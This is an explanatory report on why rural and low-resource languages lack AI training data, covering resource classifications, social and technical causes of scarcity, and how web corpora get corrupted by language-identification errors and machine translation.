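# Creating local-language data for AI in rural and low-resource communities

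## Languages, training data and what "low-resource" means

AI systems that write, translate or transcribe a language learn it from examples, mostly digital text and recorded speech. People speak about 7,000 languages, but a few dozen supply nearly all the examples. A low-resource language is one with too little usable digital text, speech or annotation to train and test AI systems well, however many people speak it. Many are also rural languages, a shorthand for minority and regional languages that people speak mainly outside cities and seldom use in writing, schooling or administration. Universities, companies, governments and speakers now produce new text and recordings in low-resource languages. The results they can achieve depend first on which kind of data a language lacks.

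### How models learn from text and speech

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of text or recordings prepared for study or training. Most of the text comes from a web crawl, an automated copy of a large number of web pages. Language identification software labels the language of each page, and another program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text with correct answers, because the next token is itself the answer, so developers can train on trillions of tokens. But because most of the text comes from the web, a language with few web pages starts with far less training data.

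A model can gain ability in one language from training on others, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Training on Spanish, for example, also improves a model's Galician. This transfer gives models some command of languages that have far too little text of their own to train a model. Developers can add to that ability by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a few thousand translated health leaflets. They can also add synthetic data, which is training text or speech produced by a machine instead of a person.

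Speech recognition, which converts recorded speech into text, needs a different kind of example, a recording paired with its transcript. The model produces text for the recording, and the training procedure compares that text with the transcript and corrects the model. Some systems first learn general patterns of sound from recordings alone, which reduces the transcription they need, but they still need transcripts to connect sounds with spellings. The cheapest pairs come from scripted speech, in which people read out sentences they were given, so the transcript exists before the recording. In spontaneous speech, people use their own words, often in response to a picture or a question, and somebody has to transcribe the recording afterwards. Spontaneous recordings are closer to ordinary talk, including code-switching, which means moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence.

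The usual measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. A person transcribes a recording that played no part in training, and a program lines up the recogniser's output with that transcript and counts the differences:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substitutions (words replaced with wrong ones), *D* the number of deletions (missing words), *I* the number of insertions (added words) and *N* the number of words the speaker actually said. Suppose a farmer says the ten words "the rain came early so we planted the maize today", and the recogniser returns "the rain came too early so we planted maze today". It has inserted "too", deleted the second "the" and substituted "maze" for "maize". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

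The formula gives every word the same weight, so missing "the" counts as much as missing "maize", although only the second error would make a question about crops unclear. Comparisons between languages also need care, because some languages use a single long word where English uses a phrase, and one wrong suffix makes the whole word an error.

### Raw, annotated and test data

Raw, or unlabelled, data are text and audio as people produced them. Annotated, or labelled, data include something a person has added, such as a transcript, a translation, or a mark showing which words are place names. Test data, or benchmarks, are annotated examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure how well the finished system performs. A language can have plenty of one type of data and little of another.

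Persian has plenty of raw text. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (natural language processing), describe one web corpus of 72.9 billion tokens and object to the habit of calling the language low-resource. They compared annotated Persian with annotated English task by task, allowing for each language's share of the web. Persian did comparatively well on sentence grammar and on names in news text. For natural-language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it had less annotated material than even its small web share would predict. Clinical notes, contracts, private dialogue and regional usage were also sparse, and collecting more web pages would do little to fill such gaps.

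Speech recordings often lack transcripts. *VAANI* (2026) describes an Indian project that records people district by district. For Hindi, the largest language in the collection, the paper lists 14,868 hours of audio, of which people had transcribed 957, or about 6%. For Lepcha, a Himalayan language, it lists 7.58 hours and no transcription, so the recordings cannot yet be used to train a recogniser to turn Lepcha speech into text.

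Test data are even scarcer. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, checked 8,168 languages against a set of widely used resources. The web corpus FineWeb2 includes 1,871 languages and the model Apertus includes 1,849, but only 210 languages appear in any of the nine benchmarks. That figure is somewhat too low because they chose general multilingual benchmarks and left out tests built for a single language family. Still, these nine benchmarks cannot be used to measure how well a model handles most of the languages that developers list as covered.

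Existing data may also be poor or off limits. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) lists scarcity and low quality of data as the two main limits for languages such as Swahili and Burmese. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) quotes earlier work on Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, in which researchers had 24 hours of recordings but were left with 3.46 after community members told them that using the voices of people who had died would be inappropriate. Data sovereignty is a community's authority to make such decisions about how others collect, share and use data about it or from it.

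### The six resource classes

Researchers use "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi searched 80,314 papers in the main archive of language-technology research and found 4,789 that apply the label, or a similar one, to some language in the title or abstract. These papers apply it to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with more than a billion. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 such papers closely and found no agreed meaning. Some writers meant a lack of annotated text, while others meant a lack of raw text, software, trained linguists or speakers.

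Much of the more exact vocabulary comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed 2,485 languages on two scales. For labelled data they counted the datasets in two large catalogues, those of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association. For unlabelled data they counted Wikipedia pages. They introduce the problem with two unnamed national languages of 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The first has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets; the second has 5,500 articles and 2 datasets. Across all the languages they saw six clusters, and gave them names from a race:

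| Class | Name | Data in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none of either kind | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much raw text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
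| 4 | Underdogs | Much raw text, a fair amount of labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Plenty of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Later data supports the ranking. Massoud and Ahmadi scored languages on a newer and broader set of resources, and in 96.2% of pairs drawn from different classes, the language in the higher class also had the higher score. Differences within a class are large. Of the Class 0 languages, 12% have none of the resources Massoud and Ahmadi looked for, about 41% have only grammars or dictionaries, and 47% have at least one digital resource. Nigatu and colleagues compare two Class 0 languages. Warlpiri, in Australia, is stable and has a dictionary program, while Numma-guhooni, in Kenya, is endangered and has a quarter as many speakers.

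The most serious omission for rural languages is speech. Joshi and colleagues measure unlabelled data by Wikipedia, which is text, so a language with a thousand hours of untranscribed radio and no Wikipedia edition scores zero. A transcribed speech collection counts only if one of the two catalogues lists it, and then as a single item, however many hours it contains. They left out an archive network that includes audio recordings because they wanted to keep to datasets commonly used in their field. The index in *ABAQUS* has no component for speech. Its six components are text corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel (translated) text.

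The classes also hide differences between dialects, because each class is assigned to a language name. Arabic is in Class 5 because of its written standard, but researchers still describe the Arabic dialects that people speak at home as low-resource. Classifying by name can also understate how much data is available. Massoud and Ahmadi give Malay, which has some 250 million speakers on the broadest count, a score of only 24 out of 100, because researchers file most data from that group of closely related varieties under Indonesian.

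In *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, Keet and Khumalo (2023) point out that the thousands of languages missing from the table form an implicit seventh class, the "not even considered". One of them, Mpiemo, has software that labels parts of speech, which many languages in the table lack.

### Few speakers and few data

Many low-resource languages have few speakers, but the number of speakers is only loosely related to the resources a language has. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the number of models, with both on a logarithmic scale. Nigerian Pidgin, with around 85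 million speakers, had 10 models, and Chittagonian, with around 13 million, had one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. These counts show where developers put their effort, but not how good the models are.

Web text is uneven in the same way. Common Crawl is a non-profit foundation whose crawls are a standard source of training text. Mortazavi and colleagues report that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages in its July 2026 crawl, and Arabic of 0.65%. English has roughly four times as many speakers as Arabic, counting second-language speakers, but about 62 times as many pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares speaker numbers with page shares from an earlier 2026 crawl. Tagalog, with about 80 million speakers, had 0.010% of pages, while Icelandic, with 370,000, had 0.038%. Icelandic therefore had about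 800 times as many pages per speaker as Tagalog.

These shares are estimates, and they are least reliable for the languages that matter most to this report. Common Crawl labels pages with a detector that can identify 160 languages, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation. A page in any other language gets the wrong label or none, so most of the world's languages have no measured share. Burkert and colleagues add that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. That undercount doesn't affect the comparison of Tagalog with Icelandic, since both use the Latin alphabet.

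Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, call languages that are strong in daily life but nearly absent online "Invisible Giants", and put 27% of the world's languages in that group. Their leading example is Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers. A language qualifies if it is above the median for vitality, a score that combines the number of speakers with how reliably the language passes to the next generation, and below the median for digital presence. The name fits Javanese better than the group as a whole, because half of all languages are above the median for vitality and many of those have far fewer than a million speakers.

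### Why "rural" matters

Rural and low-resource are different properties, although they often occur together. People speak Nigerian Pidgin all over Lagos, but it is still short of data. Rural languages differ from others in how people use them, which affects both the data that exist and the systems that would be useful.

Many of these languages are spoken more than they are written. A widely copied definition of low-resource languages, which Keet and Khumalo quote, begins with the lack of "a unique writing system or stable orthography". A web crawl collects little text in a language that is rarely written. Where spelling is unsettled, two careful transcribers may write the same word differently, so a speech recogniser's word error rate can include words that differ from the reference transcript only in spelling. People who have never written their language are also more likely to speak to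 a phone than to type into it, so a language model is of no use to them until speech recognition works.

Rural areas also differ from cities in internet access and schooling, and both differences contribute to the scarcity of language data. Almost three-quarters of the world's population is online, according to *Facts and Figures* from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, but the gap between town and country remains wide in regions where internet use is low. Occhini and colleagues cite a UNESCO estimate that 40% of people have no access to education in a language they speak or understand. A child who learns to read only in a national language will probably write messages in it too, even if the family speaks another language at home. Nigatu and colleagues quote one account from work with Indigenous communities in which people most want to preserve the speech of elders, who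 may have the least access to phones and computers.

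## Why rural languages leave so little digital text and speech

Before a sentence can enter a text corpus, somebody has to write it in a spelling that others can read, type it and put it where a web crawler can copy it. Speech needs no spelling, but somebody still has to record it and let others use the recording. Speakers of rural languages face obstacles at each of these steps, and each obstacle further reduces the amount of text and speech available.

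### Writing, schooling and government

About 2.7 million people in central and southern India speak Gondi, which is mainly an oral language. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (Mehta, Diddee and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gondi has no standard variety. An earlier survey it cites found seven dialects whose speakers could not understand one another. CGNet Swara, a citizen-journalism platform, collected vocabulary from speakers in six states and found as many as eight words for "water". Anyone who writes Gondi therefore has to choose a dialect, and many Gonds will struggle to understand the text. One of the few news bulletins in the language uses a central variety that southern Gonds find hard to follow.

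Government policy gives Gonds little practice in writing their language. Gondi is not on the Eighth Schedule of the Indian constitution, a list of recognised languages. Mehta and colleagues say that schools therefore cannot teach in Gondi and candidates for government jobs cannot take exams in it. Gondi has no television channel, and the national radio broadcaster has no regular Gondi news. Only about a quarter of the 11.3 million members of the Gond tribe still speak Gondi as a first language. Those who go to school learn to write in Hindi, Telugu or another state language.

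Many African governments also do little of their work in Indigenous languages. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nigeria recognises three of its 512 Indigenous languages at regional level, and that Ghana recognises ten of 73. Schools that use an Indigenous language usually do so only in the early years and alongside a foreign one. Major newspapers and government publications appear mainly in English, French or Portuguese. A web crawl will find few laws, textbooks or news reports in Indigenous languages, because few have been written. In Senegal, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026), the lack of a standard transliteration makes it hard to combine text from different dialects and scripts, which reinforces the dominance of Wolof.

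### Keyboards, phones and networks

People who can write a language still need a way to type it. Computers store each letter as a number, and the Unicode standard fixes which number stands for which letter. Fulani, a language of herders and farmers across West Africa, has an alphabet called Adlam, which two brothers in Guinea devised in 1989. Unicode did not include Adlam until 2016. Before then, writers could use special fonts that displayed other letters as Adlam, but a web crawler would have stored only those other letters. *Digitally-disadvantaged languages* credits organised advocacy with speeding up digital support for Fulani in Adlam, and for Cherokee, Sámi and the Manding languages in the N'Ko script.

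Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also lack digital tools. Adebara and colleagues note that social media platforms offer no suitable text input, spell-checker or automatic translation for many African languages, and that users often respond by mixing in a dominant foreign language. Language identification software may then mislabel these messages, so they can end up in the wrong corpus.

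Phones and data cost money, and rural networks are weaker. In Bangladesh, 36.5% of people in rural areas use the internet, compared with 71.4% in towns, according to official figures that *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) cites for Bengali speakers. Only 9.2% of households own a computer, which makes long documents harder to write. The government raised a duty on mobile data from 3% in 2016 to 23% in 2024. A family that shares one phone counts as connected, but a child in that family may seldom use it.

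Roy and Roy do not think internet access is the main reason for the shortage, and their figures support them. Bengali has about 285 million speakers but supplies less than 0.5% of web content. About 47% of Bangladeshis were online at the end of 2024. If the whole country reached the urban rate, it would have roughly 50% more users. Even if Bengali content grew in proportion, its share would be under 0.8%.

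### Small markets

A translation system or speech recogniser costs about as much to build for fifty thousand speakers as for fifty million, but the income depends on how many people use it and what they can spend. In the Reuters Institute's *These pioneers are working to keep their countries' languages alive*, Jaemark Tordecilla, a media adviser in the Philippines, said reporters who interview people in regional languages cannot use AI transcription because technology companies give those languages low priority. Sannuta Raghu, who runs an AI laboratory at an Indian news site, doubted that companies had much commercial reason to support every Indian language. Both are describing companies from the outside, but languages whose speakers have more spending power do tend to have more text. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (Ranathunga and de Silva, 2022) divided each country's national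 income among its languages and found a correlation of 0.56 between a language's income and its number of Wikipedia articles.

Developers choose which languages to work on based on their own interests as well as commercial demand. In May 2013, Microsoft released a translator for Klingon, a language invented for a science-fiction series. Occhini and colleagues note that Igbo, which has tens of millions of speakers, had no machine translation system at that time.

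In Africa, these decisions have left most languages with no tools. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) counts 2,144 African languages, at least 150 of which have some form of speech recognition. A major benchmark includes 64 African languages, and language models built for the region serve 20. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* concludes that existing datasets and current investment are unlikely to be enough for most of the rest.

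### Archives, radio and copyright

Some languages have plenty of material that developers cannot reach. Yoruba had its first newspaper in 1859, and 12 Nigerian universities teach it to undergraduates, so it also has textbooks, exam papers and dissertations. Much of the speech is on the radio. *Data Flaring* (Odoje, 2022) describes visits to 20 stations in Oyo State, in south-west Nigeria, where 78% of stations broadcast at least ten hours of Yoruba a day. If that share held for all 149 stations in the south-west, they would broadcast more than 1,100 hours of Yoruba daily, though some of it would be music and repeats.

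The law requires Nigerian stations to keep archives in case of complaints, but only 5% of those Odoje approached would share any recordings. His team received a little over 40 hours. Private stations worried about profits and political pressure, and some government stations refused without giving a reason. Nigerian copyright law covers broadcasts and sound recordings, so freedom from copyright, which Odoje lists as an advantage of radio, is doubtful.

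Marivate uses the phrase "language data flaring", which he credits to 2025 work by Ife Adebara, to describe the neglect, poor digitisation and underuse of African language material. Much of this material sits in physical archives or unusable file formats. The phrase refers to the oil industry's practice of burning off natural gas instead of capturing it. The comparison is imperfect, since burnt gas is gone while a tape can last for decades. It also treats every unused recording as waste, although a family or a radio station may have good reasons to keep one private.

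*Sunflower* (2025), a project to build language models for Uganda, found that much of the material in Ugandan languages existed only on paper or as audio, and had to scan or transcribe it. Copyright is a further barrier, because most writing in a rural language is recent and much of it is still protected. Odoje obtained 14,216 pairs of translated sentences from just four Yoruba literary works, but he would need permission to use the rest of the literature, and many of the books use an older spelling. In *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026), scholars and developers in Serbia say that restrictive copyright and insufficient digitisation hold back even a national language. Occhini and colleagues found more models for Latin than its use today would justify, and they suggest that its copyright-free texts are one reason.

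Researchers also overlook datasets that already exist. In *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, Tan and Duan (2026) found that 141 of the 200 most widely spoken languages had almost no entries in two major catalogues. They then used a language model to search research papers for datasets in these languages and checked the results by hand. They found 609 datasets, but these covered only 53 of the languages, and 196 were for Indonesian alone. Only 356 still had working public links. The search was limited to 400 papers per language, so it will have missed some datasets, but it found none for 88 widely spoken languages. Better catalogues would help Indonesian far more than they would help most rural languages.

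### How unevenly models and datasets are spread

Occhini and colleagues measured the combined result of these causes by counting datasets and models on Hugging Face for 6,003 languages that have at least one documented word and a known location. They tracked changes using archived copies of the site from every December between 2020 and 2025. They included speech systems so that the counts would not leave out oral languages altogether.

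They ranked the languages by number of models and fitted a power law,

$$x(k) = \frac{C}{k^{\alpha}}$$

where *x(k)* is the number of models for the language at rank *k*, *C* is a constant and *α* sets how quickly the numbers fall. One curve did not fit all the languages. For the highest-ranked, *α* was 0.89, so a language at rank 80 would have about 46% fewer models than one at rank 40. Further down, *α* was 1.69, and doubling the rank cut the number of models by about 69%. The change comes near rank 116, at Maithili, which, unlike Gondi, is on India's Eighth Schedule. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of states or international bodies.

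The number of speakers explains much less. In the regression behind the 30% figure (R² = 0.304), a language with ten times as many speakers had only about twice as many models. Leaving out the 20 most spoken languages hardly changed the result. But the regression covers only the 1,732 languages with at least one model, so it can't measure how much the number of speakers affects whether a language has any model at all, and it may understate the importance of that number.

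The study also gives a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every language has the same number of models and datasets and close to 1 when one language has nearly all of them. It was 0.910 for all models and datasets, and 0.966 for those dedicated to a single language. The first figure is lower because a multilingual model is counted once for every language on its list, including languages it may handle badly.

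The counts do not measure quality, so Occhini and colleagues looked for benchmarks in published papers as a partial check and found the same concentration. A language at about rank 196 had only an even chance of appearing in any benchmark, so for most languages below that rank there is little published evidence of whether the listed models work.

Occhini and colleagues also claim that the divide is widening "exponentially", but the evidence for this is weaker. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four each, so the absolute gap has certainly grown. Relative inequality may not have. If English went from 50,000 models to 100,000 and another language from 5 to 10, the gap would double but the ratio would stay the same. A Gini coefficient for each year would help settle this, but they do not give one. They report how far each year's counts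 lay from a standard power law with *α* equal to 1. For models, that distance rose from 0.417 in 2020 to 1.130 in 2023, then fell to 0.668 in 2024. For datasets, it fell from 0.801 to 0.133 in 2024. Distance from a curve is not a measure of inequality, but these numbers do not show steady widening. They also say that one more English model adds little to what English speakers can already do.

### Why official status matters more than population

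Ranathunga and de Silva provide the clearest comparison between status and size. In late 2021, they checked which languages had various digital resources, using categories from Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of languages. People use an "institutional" language in schools, government or the media as well as at home. A "stable" language lacks that support, but families pass it on to their children. A "large" language has more than a million speakers.

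| Share of languages with each resource | Large institutional | Mid-size institutional | Large stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edition | 66.8% | 22.1% | 18.1% |
| Hugging Face dataset | 55.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Facebook interface | 47.0% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Google Translate | 41.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |

Size clearly matters, because large institutional languages were much more likely to have a Hugging Face dataset than mid-size ones. But among large languages, those with institutional support were eight times as likely to have one as those without it, and even mid-size institutional languages were more likely to have one than large stable languages.

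A ministry, school system or newspaper that uses a language produces text in it every working day, whether or not anyone plans to use that text for AI. It also trains writers, helps standardize spelling and gives companies a reason to supply keyboards. Another million people who speak a language only at home add a great deal of conversation, but it is rarely written down or recorded.

A language can have official status and still receive little institutional support. Swahili is an official language of the African Union, but Adebara and colleagues found that the Union's website and official documents remain in English and French. South Africa recognises isiNdebele, yet Techsoma Africa reports that researchers had such trouble finding written material in it that they used a government manual for goat herders.

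For *The African Languages Lab* (2025), Wang, Ajibola and colleagues collected text in 40 African languages, including 2.94 billion tokens of Amharic but only 109 million of Bambara. They credit institutional support for the high totals, but they also have more than three times as much Yoruba as Swahili, even though Swahili is a national language in Tanzania and Kenya. Much of their text comes from earlier web collections, so the totals partly reflect what other people chose to gather. Languages also rank differently for speech than for text: Luganda has only 121 million tokens of text in their collection, but its 1,728 hours of transcribed speech are among the highest totals.

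In a further regression, Occhini and colleagues tested which features of a language predict how many models it has. A Bible translation, the number of speakers, and the amounts of translated text and recorded speech were significant predictors, but institutional status was not. Institutions could still matter, because if they help a language mainly by producing text, status will add little to a prediction that already counts the text. The Bible result fits this explanation, since missionaries often devised a spelling for an unwritten language and then published a long book in it that also exists in hundreds of other languages.

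### Vitality and digital presence

Khanna and Li measure the same imbalance for 7,613 languages by subtracting a vitality score from a digital presence score, which combines web pages, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and language archives. A negative result means a language is stronger in daily life than online. Besides the Invisible Giants, they describe Strongholds, which are high on both scores (33% of languages), Fading Voices, which are low on both (36%), and Digital Echoes, which are stronger online than in daily life (6%).

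These shares do not fit the median cut-offs Khanna and Li say they used. Strongholds and Invisible Giants together make up 60% of languages, but no more than half can be above a median. With true median splits, there would be about as many Digital Echoes as Invisible Giants. The size of each group therefore depends on where Khanna and Li set the cut-offs, so the 27% figure for Invisible Giants means little by itself.

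Khanna and Li's scores are negative for much of Africa and positive for much of Europe, which matches the pattern Occhini and colleagues found in the number of models per speaker. Khanna and Li attribute this to language hierarchies that colonial governments set up and later institutions kept. The history of schooling and government in Nigeria or Ghana fits their account, but their scores cannot separate the effects of colonial history from those of present-day income or internet access. National wealth does not guarantee support for small languages either. According to Occhini and colleagues, 14.7% of Nigeria's languages have at least one model, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia.

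### Whether missing tools discourage writing

Several of these researchers describe a feedback loop. A language with little text gets poor tools, or none, so its speakers find it easier to write in another language. They then produce less new text, which leaves little for training the next generation of models. Developers may be in a similar loop, avoiding languages with few datasets and so creating no new ones.

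The evidence about speakers is mostly descriptive. Adebara and colleagues report that people mix languages when tools are missing, and Ranathunga and de Silva argue that an interface in someone's own language encourages them to write in it. The Gondi project offers a hint that tools matter. Once people had an app and a WhatsApp service for translating, 219 volunteers translated nearly 55,000 sentences. But they had joined an organised campaign, which is different from choosing to write to a friend in Gondi.

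Occhini and colleagues found that the same languages stayed at the top and bottom of their ranking year after year. Wang and colleagues counted between 20 and 70 papers on the largest world languages for every paper on the largest African languages, depending on the database. Both findings are compatible with a loop in which missing tools lead people to write less, leaving developers less text to build tools from, but they do not prove it. A language whose speakers are poor, and whose government does not use it, would stay near the bottom every year even if missing tools had no effect on anyone's behaviour. Khanna and Li, who assert the loop most strongly, acknowledge that they have no data over time. A proper test would compare how much people write before and after a keyboard or spell-checker arrives, using similar languages that did not get one as a control, but none of these studies does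 this.

People may also use their languages on phones far more than public data show. Khanna and Li note that their scores leave out private messages. Moïse Mounkoro, who advises a West African fact-checking app, told the Reuters Institute that most conversations in Mali take place through WhatsApp voice messages. This speech is digital, but it stays on people's phones, where crawlers can't collect it.

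## How language data are lost or corrupted before training

Suppose a farmers' association posts a page of planting advice in a small language. Its members have overcome the problems of spelling, keyboards and cost. Several programs must still process the page correctly before a model can learn from it, and any of them may discard it or file it with thousands of pages in other languages.

### From web page to training set

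*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes building the corpus of that name from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from April 2024. Common Crawl's crawler finds new pages by following links and copies only a sample of the web, so it may never reach a page that few other sites link to. If it does reach the page, a program strips out menus and code and keeps the text.

Next, language identification software compares short runs of letters on the page with those typical of each language it covers, then gives the page a label and a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues used GlotLID, which recognises about 1,880 languages, many more than Common Crawl's own detector. They discarded pages with low confidence scores, but the cut-off is hard to choose. The best-performing cut-off for Swahili removed almost 65% of the pages that GlotLID had given that label, presumably including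 some that were correctly labelled.

Another program looks for near-copies by comparing five-word sequences and keeps one page from each group of matches. It must first split the text into words, which is difficult in scripts that don't put spaces between them. For languages without word-splitting software, Penedo and colleagues used a program made for the most closely related language.

Quality filters then remove pages that do not look like ordinary prose. One rule requires a page to contain at least two of the language's most common words. Penedo and colleagues took those words largely from Wikipedia, and found that some editions contained so much English that English words ended up among the common words. Other rules are based on word length, repetition and how many lines end in punctuation. A planting calendar or a list of market prices may fail these rules even though a farmer would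 find it useful.

Penedo and colleagues chose the settings by training small models in nine languages, all with tens of millions of speakers. Most smaller languages had too little text and too few tests for the same experiment. The finished corpus covers 1,868 language-script pairs, 642 of which have 100 documents or fewer.

### Why an accurate identifier can produce a bad corpus

A crawl of a billion pages might include 1,000 in the language of the planting advice. A language identifier that finds 95% of those pages and wrongly accepts only 0.01% of the rest would collect 950 real pages and about 100,000 false ones, so less than 1% of the resulting corpus would be in that language.

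Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the general formula:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}$$

Precision is the share of collected pages that really are in the language. Here *x* is the language's share of the whole crawl, *r* is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and *f* is the share of other pages that it wrongly accepts. With the same *r* and *f*, a language with 10 million of the billion pages would get a corpus that is 99% genuine. For the language with 1,000 pages, the identifier would have to wrongly accept no more than about one in a million of the other pages for even half the corpus to be genuine.

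Ordinary tests hide the problem because they contain similar numbers of sentences in each language. Caswell and colleagues trained language identifiers on up to 1,629 languages and got excellent scores on such tests. But when they used similar identifiers on a web crawl, for many smaller languages only about 5% of the collected text was in the right language.

The false pages also tend to resemble one another. Half of the text collected for Oromo, a major language of Ethiopia, was English containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess" and "sa" are common letter sequences in Oromo. Most of the "Chechen" was Russian with a space between every letter. Most of the "Uyghur" was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, languages the identifier had learned to recognise only in Cyrillic. Nigerian Pidgin is especially hard to collect because it looks like English, which is so common on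 the web.

Identifiers have improved since then, but they still do much worse on web pages than on clean text. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, asked speakers to label lines of web text in 109 languages and used the labelled lines to test eight identifiers. They report F1, a score out of 100 that falls if an identifier misses real examples or accepts false ones. On the languages it covers, GlotLID scored 96.5 on a set of professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text. The web score is itself biased, because they used existing identifiers, including GlotLID, to find pages for the speakers to label, so the test leaves out pages that all of those identifiers missed.

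OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, scored 70.3 on a mixed test of language identification in 1,351 languages, while GlotLID scored 90.0. The gap was wider on African languages, where GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. More recent models may do better, but running one on billions of pages would cost far more than running a small language identifier.

### What people find when they read the corpora

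Developers used to judge web corpora mainly by how well models trained on them performed, usually in larger languages. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) instead had 51 volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections. The volunteers marked each line as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language or not language at all. In 87 of the corpora, fewer than half the lines were usable, and 15 of those had no correct lines.

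Overall averages can conceal poor data in languages with little text. Kreutzer and colleagues rated 93% of mC4, a collection in about 100 languages, as correct when they weighted each language by how much text it had, but only 72% when they counted every language equally. Much of the "Hawaiian" in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another collection, 48 of 417 language codes were for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish. The crawler had probably copied the text from web pages that carried sign-language videos.

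Kreutzer and colleagues chose many of the smallest corpora, so their figures do not describe an average language. Each line had one rater, who sometimes did not speak the language, and the researchers told raters to be lenient. They also did not estimate how much of the text was machine-translated, so some lines they counted as correct may not have been written by a person.

By 2025, developers could remove more of the wrong-language text. For each language, Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in it and rare in others, then counted the documents that contained none of them. Most of the roughly 1,900 languages had very few such documents, but in about a third, they made up more than 10% of the total. The researchers filtered the data for those languages again, and a manual check of three smaller languages found that precision had risen by almost 30% for some.

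Individual languages can still have very poor corpora. Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker read 100 random examples from each of the main Lombard corpora. The table shows four corpora collected from the web and, in the last row, one that people translated by hand.

| Corpus | Lombard entries | Usable in sample | Main problem |
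|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (paired with English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | Wrong translations, other languages and noise |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | Related languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | Boilerplate and other languages, including Romanian car advertisements |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | Bot-written Wikipedia entries on towns and stations |
| OLDI Seed (paired with English) | 6,193 | 99% | No text in Eastern Lombard spelling |

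If 1% of NLLB's Lombard sentence pairs are usable, that would be about 87,000 pairs, many more than in OLDI Seed. But the 1% estimate comes from a single usable pair in the sample, and nobody has a reliable way to find the others. The size of a web corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much text a developer can use.

### Machine-translated pages

A web page in the right language may be a machine translation. Website owners can add automatic translation at almost no cost, and a crawler then copies every version. Developers sometimes translate text into a small language on purpose, but they know which sentences are synthetic, whereas crawled text has no label to show this.

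Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine-translated text by grouping web sentences that translate one another. Their collection had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, from crawls between 2017 and 2020. Of these sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages. Sentences in the ten languages with the most data belonged to groups covering an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least.

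Thompson and colleagues then used software to estimate translation quality. Sentences that existed in two languages scored 74.5 on average, while those in eight or more scored 68.3, which suggests that machines had produced many of the latter. Sentences that existed in more languages were also shorter and more often gave opinions or advice. When the researchers searched for the origins of 100 of these, they found that most came from low-effort English articles, such as tips for new boat owners, probably published to earn advertising revenue.

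The 57.1% is a share of translated sentences, not of the whole web. Only 9.4% of English sentences had any translation in the collection, and Thompson and colleagues could not calculate that share for the 36 smallest languages. They also measured translation quality only between large languages such as English, German and Chinese. The claim that translations in small languages are machine-made is therefore an inference. These sentences mostly come from large groups, and large groups look machine-made wherever anyone has measured quality.

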